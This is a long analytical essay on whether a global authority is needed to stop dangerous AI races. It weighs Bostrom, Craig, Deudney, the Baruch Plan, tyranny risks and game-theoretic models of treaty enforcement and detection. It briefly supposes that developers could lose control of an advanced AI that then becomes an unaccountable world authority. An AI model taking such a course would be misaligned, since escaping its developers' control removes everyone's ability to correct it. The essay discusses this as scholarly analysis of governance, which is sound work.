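The Cold War is Bostrom's main evidence that states would fail. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. They could have reduced it substantially by scrapping all or most of their weapons, though either might later have built new ones. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom attributes this to the lack of an authority that could enforce a treaty and compel the parties to compromise.

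How bad a failure this was depends on how close the world came to war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near-misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom adds that other prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of war was always very low.

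Waltz's view raises a second difficulty. The international relations scholar Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that Waltz regarded nuclear deterrence as an essentially perfect defence and expected that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war. A government that believes this would rather keep its weapons. Some of what Bostrom counts as failed coordination may therefore have been disagreement about whether disarmament was a good idea.

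There are good reasons to doubt that deterrence is so dependable. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, cites a war game about a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. This is evidence about how a war might escalate, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is to begin. Lewis-Jones concludes that the present order cannot keep humanity safe, but he proposes "common security", in which the great powers seek safety together with their rivals. He thinks this will succeed only if governments see humanity's survival as part of their own national interest. So a person can reject deterrence, as Bostrom does, without accepting that a global authority is the only alternative.

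Nuclear disarmament may also have been harder than an agreement on AI would be. Bostrom acknowledges that total disarmament might have to include terms on conventional forces to preserve the military balance. The superpowers would also have had to give up weapons their defence plans already relied on. States that agreed to hold back before anyone had built the dangerous kind of AI would have less to give up, though they would also have less proof of the danger.

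His other evidence is mixed. Efforts against global warming do not inspire confidence, he writes, while the Montreal Protocol succeeded. He also writes that "human history is covered head to foot with the pockmarks of war", but war is weaker evidence than it looks because many of those wars took place inside states, under a government that was supposed to prevent them. States have often failed at such problems and sometimes succeeded, which is a good reason to worry but doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable.

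### The attempt of 1946

The strongest historical case for a global authority comes from the year after Hiroshima, when the United States considered putting atomic weapons under international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of early 1946 proposed setting up international inspection and gradually transferring American atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a new United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

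Then a reporter revealed that Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. President Truman and his advisers could not accept the risk of giving up the bomb while the Soviets secretly built one. According to Craig, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating inadequate. Truman had the financier Bernard Baruch present a tougher version to the United Nations in June. The United States would hand over nothing until inspection was fully in place, and no power could veto Security Council action against a violator. The Americans knew that Stalin already had an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew, so accepting the plan would have exposed his country to punishment. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote, and the plan failed.

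Craig concludes that neither state would disarm under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. That government would take over all nuclear weapons and have the power to stop anyone from making more. He considers a widespread moral rejection of nuclear weapons insufficient, because people could change their minds again.

His evidence shows how demanding governments can be when their survival is at stake. But Stalin also objected to who would run the agency, since in 1946 only the United States could have staffed and led it. Craig accepts that states will refuse a world government that a rival effectively dominates. The distrust that defeated a modest agency would probably have defeated a powerful one more quickly. The episode supports the claim that weak arrangements are unreliable, but it also makes the strong arrangement look unobtainable.

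It also bears on the number of powers. In his 2005 note, Bostrom worried about "a large number of independent agencies", but by 2019 he acknowledged that a Type-2a danger might involve only two superpowers or a handful of states. In 1946, two were enough to prevent a deal. A small number still helps, because each state knows whom to watch, but this advantage may not last if dangerous AI becomes cheap. The problem could then spread from two governments to fifty, and eventually become a Type-1 problem, in which small groups also have the capability.

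AI might not require the near-perfect guarantee that the Joint Chiefs wanted. A country that had given up its atomic weapons would have been nearly helpless against a secret arsenal, but one that has paused AI development still has its chips and researchers, and could start again if it caught a rival cheating. Whether restarting would be enough depends on how large a lead the rival could build before anyone noticed.

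### Whether an authority would make the problem simple

With effective global governance, Bostrom writes, the solution to a Type-2a problem "becomes trivial", since the authority can prohibit the destructive use. By specifying "effective" governance, he compares an authority that is assumed to work with treaties as they have actually performed. To find hidden laboratories, a real authority would need much the same inspectors and monitoring equipment as a treaty would. Neither arrangement is safe if those methods can't detect a secret project. If they can, the authority adds the power to enter without permission and to punish a violator that would otherwise be too strong to punish.

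That second power is the harder one to establish. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly on the weapons of war could not make a nuclear power obey, and that a confrontation would lead to war or to the government's collapse. If he is right, a body that governed only AI could not compel the United States or China unless it could also overcome their armed forces. The seemingly simple solution would then require a political change much larger than the original problem.

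The political theorist Daniel Deudney disagrees that the change has to be so large. As Craig describes his position, Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the present system of states, but considers a hierarchical world state unnecessary and dangerous. Ordinary states have powerful armies because they face enemies abroad. A world government would have no outside enemies, so its founders could deny it the means of repression. Deudney proposes a network of strong arms control institutions through which states restrain one another, with power divided among many bodies.

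Craig replies that undemocratic nuclear powers would regard this network as American rule and stay out, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. This is a serious problem for Deudney, but also for Craig, because those powers would have at least as much reason to stay out of a world state. The objection therefore cannot be used to choose between the two proposals. Craig and Deudney disagree about whether arms control institutions would work once the great powers had joined, and the failure of 1946 cannot settle that, since the great powers never joined.

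A global authority could also create new risks. In a note, Bostrom concedes that better global coordination might in theory raise the world's total vulnerability. For example, leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that lead to Type-0 accidents. Rivalry makes developers hurry, but it also keeps one government's misjudgement from binding everyone, whereas a single authority that wrongly declared a technology safe could approve it for the whole world.

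### How much warning there would be

Bostrom doubts that it would work for governments to set up a global authority only once a black ball comes into view. Negotiators need time to explain why the authority is necessary, answer objections, agree on terms and build institutions. A few reluctant states or domestic opponents can hold up the process for decades, and one government may change its mind before another is ready to join.

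The danger might come sooner than that. Bostrom thinks there could be little time between a clear warning and the point when protection must be in place. The clear warning might even come too late if people can deny the danger, or if officials cannot explain it without revealing how to cause it. He considers the possibility that a greater danger would produce a stronger will to act "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". The technology could also make agreement harder to reach than it was over nuclear weapons.

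This is probably the best part of his case, because he only has to show that states are slow to agree, not that they can never agree. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, gives a related warning. Researchers may take years, or even decades, to solve the main safety problems, and developers caught up in a race would struggle to stop for that long.

But slowness counts against a global authority at least as much as against a treaty. Two governments could sign a limited agreement in a year or two if both were frightened enough, whereas persuading every great power to accept a superior would presumably take much longer. Bostrom notes that one state could impose a solution faster, but only if it already had overwhelming power. The timing argument is a good reason to prepare early, but governments can prepare inspection methods and draft treaties early too. They have had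 some notice with AI, since researchers were writing about the danger of a race long before anyone could build the systems they were worried about.

### What "reliably" and "general" require

Protecting civilisation from dangerous technologies in general demands much more than stopping one race. Suppose that separate treaties controlled AI and nine other dangerous technologies, each treaty had a 95 per cent chance of holding, and failures were independent. The AI treaty would have a 95 per cent chance of holding, but the chance that all ten held would be only about 60 per cent. Anyone responsible for all ten would therefore have good reason to want something stronger.

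How long an agreement must last matters in a similar way. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred. Bostrom himself describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. One closes when protective technology becomes good enough and affordable, but it may be permanent if no protection is possible. Nobody knows how long advanced AI would remain dangerous. If researchers could learn to make it safe within ten or twenty years, an imperfect agreement might last long enough. If the danger continued for as long as anyone could build the technology, small annual risks would add up, and the case for a global authority would be much stronger.

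Much of the argument depends on what counts as "reliably" stopping a race. Bostrom doesn't specify how much risk would be acceptable, and a government might reasonably accept a 5 per cent chance of failure if the alternative were a world state with its own dangers.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to scenarios such as "easy nukes", and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt is fair, but Bostrom's argument needs only one sufficiently dangerous invention, which can appear without any such trend. The warning is harder to answer, because Bostrom deliberately leaves most of the drawbacks of governance out of his analysis.

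In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random. Engineers develop technologies step by step from earlier ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead to dangerous results and steer away from them in advance. Ćirković compares this to a good mechanic, who doesn't need to monitor every part of a car because he knows which ones tend to fail. He offers such mapping as an addition to Bostrom's framework, not a refutation of it.

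Mapping could lengthen the warning period, which would weaken the timing argument, but it would do less to change the incentives. In a Type-2a case, the rivals may know exactly where the black ball is and pursue it anyway, because each fears that the other will get there first. A map might even help them find it. Steering research away from a danger would also require the leading states to agree, and securing such agreement is the problem the authority was supposed to solve. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but he does not think this is enough where protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

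### How little authority the argument requires

Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than its reputation suggests. He limits the authority to the gravest disputes and accepts that a dominant superpower could fill the role. He also writes that the argument does not require the authority to use only fully legitimate means. He means that other means could be effective, and he does not recommend them.

The hypothesis itself requires even less. Part of the semi-anarchic default condition is that the world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems. If a few treaties reliably solved the gravest of these problems, the world would to that extent have left the condition without creating a supreme power. So the hypothesis could be true and a global authority still unnecessary. To show that a global authority is necessary, Bostrom needs the further claim that only compulsion would be reliable,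 and his evidence for that is mostly the nuclear record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the matter as unsettled, listing among its open problems the "minimal amount of intervention" in other countries that would keep the world stable.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the political use of arguments like this one. They warn that a government claiming to protect humanity may be pursuing the interests of a dominant power in humanity's name. They also report that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize Bostrom for blurring the difference between a threat, which is direct and looming, and a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. People usually accept emergency measures against threats, but if the mere possibility of danger can justify them, the emergency may never end.

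Bostrom's best reply is that his claim is conditional. He writes that the reason for global governance is strong roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so a remote possibility would justify little. He also lists several of the drawbacks, including tyranny. His reply answers the charge that he treats every risk as an emergency, but it leaves open who would estimate the probability. A state that wanted to dominate others would have a motive to overestimate it.

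According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), explosive technological growth could make one country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and it could then become the de facto world government. A government might therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument for an authority and decide to build advanced AI first, so that it could impose the rules on everyone else. Until it succeeded, it would be another competitor in the race, with the same reasons as the others to cut corners on safety.

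## How a global authority might arise, and what could go wrong with it

The winner of a race to build advanced AI could set up a global authority, states could create one by treaty, or a state that already dominated the others could impose one. Bostrom considers all three routes in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI far beyond human abilities. His case for a global authority is much stronger if a treaty could create it, because an authority that can be set up only by winning a race or a war is a poor remedy for arms races.

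### Creating an authority by treaty

Every state able to build the dangerous technology would have to accept an authority above it, including any state that expected to win the race. In his 2005 note, Bostrom suggests that support could grow as coordination problems become more obvious, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. His examples are the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both came out of world wars. These examples are discouraging because the wars killed tens of millions of people, and neither body could give orders to a great power.

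In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "unification by treaty" between several powers that already have very advanced AI. A treaty could help them avoid wars and arms races, and settle space without competing to claim it. Such deals are usually hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce, but he thinks new technology might make this easier. However, the powers would make this treaty after they had built their AI, too late to affect the race to build it.

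For that earlier race, the book recommends collaboration between projects. Teams that work together have less reason to hurry, can share ideas about controlling AI, and are less likely to fight over the result. Bostrom points out that many people can share control of a project without all working on it. In the extreme case, all of humanity could sponsor a project through the UN General Assembly while a single scientist did the work. He also wants developers to commit early to building superintelligence only for everyone's benefit. A company might promise to share any profits above some astronomical level, which is an easy promise to make while hardly anyone expects to earn that much.

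A joint project would still have competitors. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that countries and companies could continue their own work alongside a "CERN for AGI", a shared laboratory like the European centre for particle physics. He doubts that any currently feasible version would be big enough to leave them far behind. It would have a monopoly only if every capable state signed a binding agreement to stop its own projects and those of its companies. Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network, had no such monopoly, and the Soviet Union and other socialist countries developed a rival called Intersputnik. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* borrows heavily from Intelsat, but expects most of the benefit to come from adding a monopoly and from making it harder for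 the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

States could instead agree that nobody will build the technology for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of such a treaty and a plan for phasing it in. The treaty's scope is far narrower than a world government's, but a state that expected to win the race would have much the same reason to refuse it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear historical case in which major powers held back a powerful military technology that they could not easily replace.

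### The Baruch Plan

The great powers came closest to international ownership of a dangerous technology in 1946. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the effort to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr took his fears of an arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt, about a year before the first atomic test. By the end of 1945, scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control, and Stalin had agreed to a UN commission on the subject. Consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer then worked out the scheme in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Baruch later toughened.

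The consultants wanted an international body to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, because they did not trust inspection alone. If governments ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove that someone was secretly diverting material to weapons. With international ownership, any such mine or plant outside the body's control would be a breach, whatever its owner claimed to be doing there. Baruch kept the international body, let it license and inspect less dangerous work, and added punishment for violators.

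The question of how to punish violators led to the dispute over the veto. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally block its decisions. Baruch demanded that violators lose this protection, which looked like a trap to Moscow. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the American side could easily outvote him. Even without the veto, the Council would have had no army. Only the United States and its allies could have punished the Soviet Union, and that would have meant a world war.

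The two sides also disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch put inspection before disarmament, which would have left the Soviet Union exposed during the transition. A few days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which would have exposed the United States instead. Negotiators often deal with this problem by having both sides take small matching steps, but that works badly when a step is irreversible. Neither side could have taken back information it had already revealed, such as the locations of Soviet factories or American knowledge of how to build a bomb.

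Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of a deal, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had, so better terms might not have saved the plan. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on LessWrong, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the UN commission ended in 1952, and states set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

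Still, a proposal that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical schemes can win wide support when a technology looks dangerous enough, even from people who think mainly about national power. They also found that this support can be cynical or short-lived, and that officials mostly improvised with poor information.

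Most of the differences they list between nuclear weapons and AI suggest that AI would be harder to control. Private companies lead its development, it is spread across the world, and it is already valuable to the economy. The public has not seen it cause anything comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima. A nuclear power also gains little from more weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas they saw no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. But they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the superpowers did in 1946. They warn that the comparison rests on a single historical case, whose outcome one large shock might have changed.

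### Imposition by a dominant state

To establish a global authority without its rivals' consent, a dominant state would have to be strong enough to defeat or intimidate them all, and its leaders would have to be willing to do so. *Superintelligence* considers the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that began a nuclear programme. Supporters of the threat included the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. A milder policy would have been to use the monopoly to bargain for a veto-free United Nations with sole control of nuclear weapons.

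Attacking Soviet cities might not have given the United States control of the world. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of the book, one participant argued that it could have. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either guess, but an American president would have had to risk a great many lives by acting on one of them.

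An attempt to impose a global authority by force could easily start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent, because a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to strike before the dominant state was ready. Bostrom noted in 2005 that creating a singleton by force is dangerous when its opponents have significant power, and that trying to stop someone else from creating one can also be dangerous. A government might use economic pressure instead. Bostrom's 2025 paper mentions that the United States could press other countries to ban competing AI projects, or use its influence over the chip supply to slow those projects. That might delay a rival, but it would not make a nuclear-armed state submit to a global authority.

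### A decisive lead in AI

A company or government could also become supreme by reaching very advanced AI well before anyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this depends on how the lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes a few weeks, a project with a lead of several months could finish before its closest rival had begun. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what they need. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. So a decisive advantage would require either a very fast transition or some way for the leader to widen the gap.

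It would also require an enormous gain in capability. The reading group discussed an estimate that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Leading developers now need far more capital than $1 billion, and a project with $100 billion would reach the same output with a hundredfold gain. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower a few armies or disrupt its opponents' ability to cooperate.

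Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. If he is right, the company's host government would end up with the advantage. Foreign governments might use sabotage or worse to stop the company before it became dominant.

A winner might also decide not to use its advantage. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer the world, and most people are too averse to risk to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. But *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what restrains human governments would not apply to an AI. If developers had lost control of the system that gave them their lead, the resulting authority might not be human.

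Relying on such a lead to end the race is circular. If the first to succeed can rule everyone else, winning is worth more and losing is worse, so every competitor has more reason to hurry. In the earlier calculation, where disaster was nine times as bad as winning was good, a state would hold back alongside its rival once the risk of disaster passed 10 per cent. If the prospect of ruling the world makes winning worth four times as much, that threshold rises to about 31 per cent, and a state that would have waited at a risk of 20 per cent now builds. Fear of the winner has a similar effect, because it raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

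This can happen even if no competitor wants to rule the world, as long as they believe somebody else will if they lose. The effect would be weaker if every serious competitor could credibly promise to share power and profits after winning. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break that promise, and nobody could enforce it.

### A tyranny without an outside

A global authority could be bad however it arose. Bostrom's 2005 note lists several things that limit the damage when a single state goes wrong: its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, foreign inventions can reach it, and its reformers can learn from more successful societies. None of these would help people under a bad singleton. He adds that better surveillance and mind control could let a singleton prevent every internal challenge and remain stable forever.

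A global authority that began well could still become a tyranny. A faction could seize it in a coup, or its officials could gradually extend their powers. If the chance of this were only 0.1 per cent a year, it would be nearly 10 per cent over a century, and the tyranny would rule everyone. Separate states may turn tyrannical more often, but they are unlikely to all do so at once.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case for taking this danger seriously in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China largely because new leaders lost the will to keep up the terror, partly due to the example of freer and richer countries. A world government would remove that example, and new technology might help rulers choose successors who would never relax control. Caplan roughly guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian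 world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more.

*Singleton*, another LessWrong essay, is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes from an informal look at history that dictatorships are not very stable, and that regimes seldom take a severe turn for the worse after their first few generations of leaders. But it questions how far this evidence applies to a global authority, because those dictatorships had neighbours and a global authority would not. Britain might not have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France nearby, and the communist governments of eastern Europe might have survived if their people had had nowhere else to go. Isolated societies such as Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns are a closer comparison, but none was a large modern democracy.

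The essay treats the choice as a comparison of two probabilities. Suppose a global authority would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent but bring a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the authority would be worth accepting, but not if the chance of tyranny were 20 per cent. Both probabilities are guesses at present, so the danger of tyranny is a strong reason for caution but does not settle whether to create such an authority.

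### Safeguards

Bostrom replied in 2005 that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. If one region adopted a ruinous economic policy, others could show that something else worked better. This is a good defence against stagnation and honest mistakes but a poor one against capture, since whoever took control of the singleton could abolish the variety.

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the international relations scholar Alexander Wendt argues that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons make it more and more dangerous to refuse them. He thinks this will lead to a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, perhaps within 100 to 200 years, though national governments could survive under it. He expects that tyranny would not last in the long run, because a world empire that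 denied its subjects recognition would face continued resistance. His timescale is far too long to help with an AI race, and his argument about tyranny fails if surveillance becomes good enough to make resistance hopeless.

Deudney, who rejects a hierarchical world state, would prevent tyranny by dividing power. One of his models is the American union between 1787 and the Civil War, in which the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. It held independent-minded states together for over seventy years without a strong central power, but it ended in a very destructive war. Each body that can block the authority from oppressing people can also block it from acting against a violator, which was the difficulty with the veto in 1946. A design that is safe against tyranny may therefore be too slow to stop a state that is months away from a dangerous AI.

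Another common proposal is to limit the authority to a single field. How well this works for AI probably depends on what the authority does. An agency that inspected data centres and prohibited certain projects would need access and some means of enforcement, but it would not have to own any advanced AI. An international project with a monopoly on building AGI would own technology that might confer a decisive strategic advantage. Even if its charter covered only AI, whoever controlled the project could end up controlling much else. Forethought's proposal therefore has to make the project hard to capture, as well as restrain the host country.

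### What Bostrom has proposed since

Bostrom's recent proposals do not depend on a global authority. In the "open global investment" model of his 2025 paper, one or more companies develop AGI under the laws of a host country, probably the United States, and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Rival powers could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. Some shares would carry extra votes, and the company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell.

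The aim is partly to make losing the race less frightening. A country that owns a fifth of the leading company receives part of its profits and has some say in what it does. Bostrom prefers this to a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live elsewhere, and he thinks governments could adopt it much sooner than they could create a new international organisation. In a preamble for LessWrong, he describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he set it out for comparison with others, not because he was highly convinced of it.

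Bostrom concedes that rivals such as China would probably keep their own projects, since the host government could still refuse to sell them the most capable systems. Dividends would do little to reassure a government that fears for its security. The model also depends on the host's promise to respect property rights once the company has become enormously valuable, and no higher body could enforce that promise. Bostrom suggests making a seizure harder by placing data centres in several countries, or by giving foreign governments cryptographic keys, so that the machines stop unless enough of those governments keep sending approval. These measures might deter a host, but one with a decisive lead would have less to fear from them.

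The paper takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, the host government would subsidise the chosen company and hinder its competitors to give it a big lead. That would reduce haste inside the country but might increase it abroad.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes up the question of delay. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom superintelligence might save from ageing and disease. In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 if it succeeds. Launching at once therefore increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everybody is above about 97 per cent. Waiting is better still if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If the risk starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in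 years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the best delay is about 2.6 years. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay is about 9.4 years. When the result is negative, the model recommends launching immediately.

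Later versions of the model allow for faster progress on safety once researchers can study the finished system. In these versions, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on precautions, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest centres were idle.

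He is much warier of a worldwide prohibition. It could become permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else, and the system for enforcing it might lead towards global totalitarianism. If enforcement were looser, development could continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. In 2019 he deliberately set aside most of the drawbacks of strong global governance, but here he gives them considerable weight.

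Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to critics that he would not endorse its focus on existing people all things considered. Whose interests count matters for global governance because it affects how long a delay seems justified, and a longer delay may need a different kind of institution. Two governments might manage a pause of a year or two between themselves. As Bostrom acknowledges, someone who also counts the interests of all future generations could favour a far longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction. It is much harder to see how rival states could maintain a pause for decades without any authority above them.

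## When rival states keep an agreement without a higher authority

Rival states have kept limits on their weapons for long periods without a higher authority to enforce them. Britain, the United States, Japan and other naval powers limited their battleships from 1922 until the mid-1930s. Washington and Moscow had agreed limits on long-range nuclear weapons for most of the years between 1972 and 2026. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party keeps it because it expects to be worse off otherwise. Whether two powers could keep a pause in AI development this way depends on how much one could gain by cheating and how soon the other could respond.

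### The threat of renewed racing

Rivals who don't trust each other can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every year, and each year the contest has probability δ of continuing for another. In each year, a state gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 5 if it races alone. Suppose also that each state holds back until the other races, and races from then on.

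A state that keeps the agreement can expect 4/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year and 2 in every later year, for a total of 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is better whenever δ is above one-third. At δ = 0.9, keeping it yields 40 and cheating yields 23.

Racing forever is a harsh response to a breach, and governments are more likely to reciprocate, speeding up after the breach and slowing down again when the other side does. This can repair an agreement after a mistake, but it requires good information, because a false alarm can lead a state to punish a rival that has done nothing wrong. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, an article about arms races that did not end in war, lists imperfect intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation among the complications.

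Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states can reduce the stakes of each exchange by dividing one large transaction into several smaller ones. Each side can then see whether the other has done its part, and loses little if the other has not.

All of this assumes there will be a next round. If racing alone for one year brought a permanent victory worth 10 a year from then on, cheating would be worth about 10/(1 − δ), compared with 4/(1 − δ) for restraint, so cheating would be the better choice for every value of δ. Patience would no longer help, because the loser couldn't punish the winner.

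AI developers release improved systems one after another, which gives them something like a repeated game. Torges makes this point in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a paper on the related problem of how developers can make their systems compatible enough to avoid costly conflict with each other. Once they agree on that, neither gains by deviating, so they don't need to monitor each other. But repetition also gives each developer a reason to hold out for the terms it prefers. The parties to an agreement to slow down could also quarrel over the terms, and they would then have to monitor each other. In Torges's simple model, coordination is close to certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that may be when it is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage anyway.

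### How likely detection has to be

A simple condition shows how good monitoring would have to be. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of the published models. Suppose a state would gain G from an undetected breakout and lose L if others found out in time to stop it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It does not pay when

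p > G/(G + L).

If the value of victory (G) equals the penalty for being caught (L), the chance of detection has to be above 50 per cent to deter cheating. It has to be above 90 per cent if G is nine times L, and above 99 per cent if G is 99 times L. Even an inspectorate that caught nine secret AI projects in ten would not deter a government that valued victory at 99 times the penalty.

A larger penalty lowers the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If G is 9 and other states can raise the penalty, L, from 1 to 9, the required chance falls from 90 to 50 per cent. But L can also be negative. If the others respond to a breach only by racing again, a cheat with a six-month head start may be better off than if it had complied, and cheating is then worthwhile even if detection is certain. To be timely, detection therefore has to come early enough to cancel the head start, as well as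 before the cheat finishes.

For the same reason, a weapon that takes years to build is much easier to control than one that takes a few months. If monitors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have a 47 per cent chance of discovering it within six months and a chance of just over 90 per cent within 22 months.

The calculation changes if the winner might lose control of its own system. Let winning be worth 9 times L and let a disaster be nine times as bad as winning is good. The gain from an undetected breakout is now an average over success and disaster:

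| Chance that the winner loses control | Average gain from an undetected breakout (in units of L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 8% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 10% or more | 0 or less | None |

The last row is the 10 per cent threshold from the earlier calculation for a single decision. An agreement can therefore hold with less inspection when states fear the technology.

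As before, though, the outcome depends on the risk each government believes in, and one that trusts its own engineers will be in the top row. An agreement that was easy to keep while governments were frightened could also become fragile as the technology came to seem safer.

### Cooperation between enemies

Two governments that would both be content with a pause might still fail to keep one. Jervis attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had reason to object to it whatever the British intended.

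The dilemma is most severe when a state cannot survive a mistake about its rival. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The argument over whether a country could tolerate a rival's lead in AI is much the same. A government can wait for clear evidence of cheating if its country could survive a rival's short lead, but otherwise it has to act on the first ambiguous sign.

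Jervis argues that cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little if others cheated for a while but a great deal if the agreement collapsed. It also helps if defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A secure ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons has much the same effect as a strong defence, and each side can preserve it without matching every weapon the other adds. Jervis wrote in 1978 that the United States spent less than 1 per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

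An equivalent for AI is hard to find. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to design vaccines or plan cyberattacks. Existing nuclear arsenals might protect a country that fell behind in AI, at least for a time, because the leading country would still have to fear retaliation. That protection would fail if the leading country could use advanced AI to find the other's missiles or disable its command systems.

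Awareness of the security dilemma can also mislead. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s, who believed needless rivalry had helped cause the First World War, were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances. An agreement based only on sympathy for a rival's fears would not protect against a rival that meant to win.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) set out an approach to arms control that did not depend on sympathy between rivals. It held that the relationship between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", as Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) recounts. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to reduce the cost and risk of arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes. They can pursue those aims by treaty, by tacit understanding or by acting alone, and sometimes by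 having more of a certain weapon.

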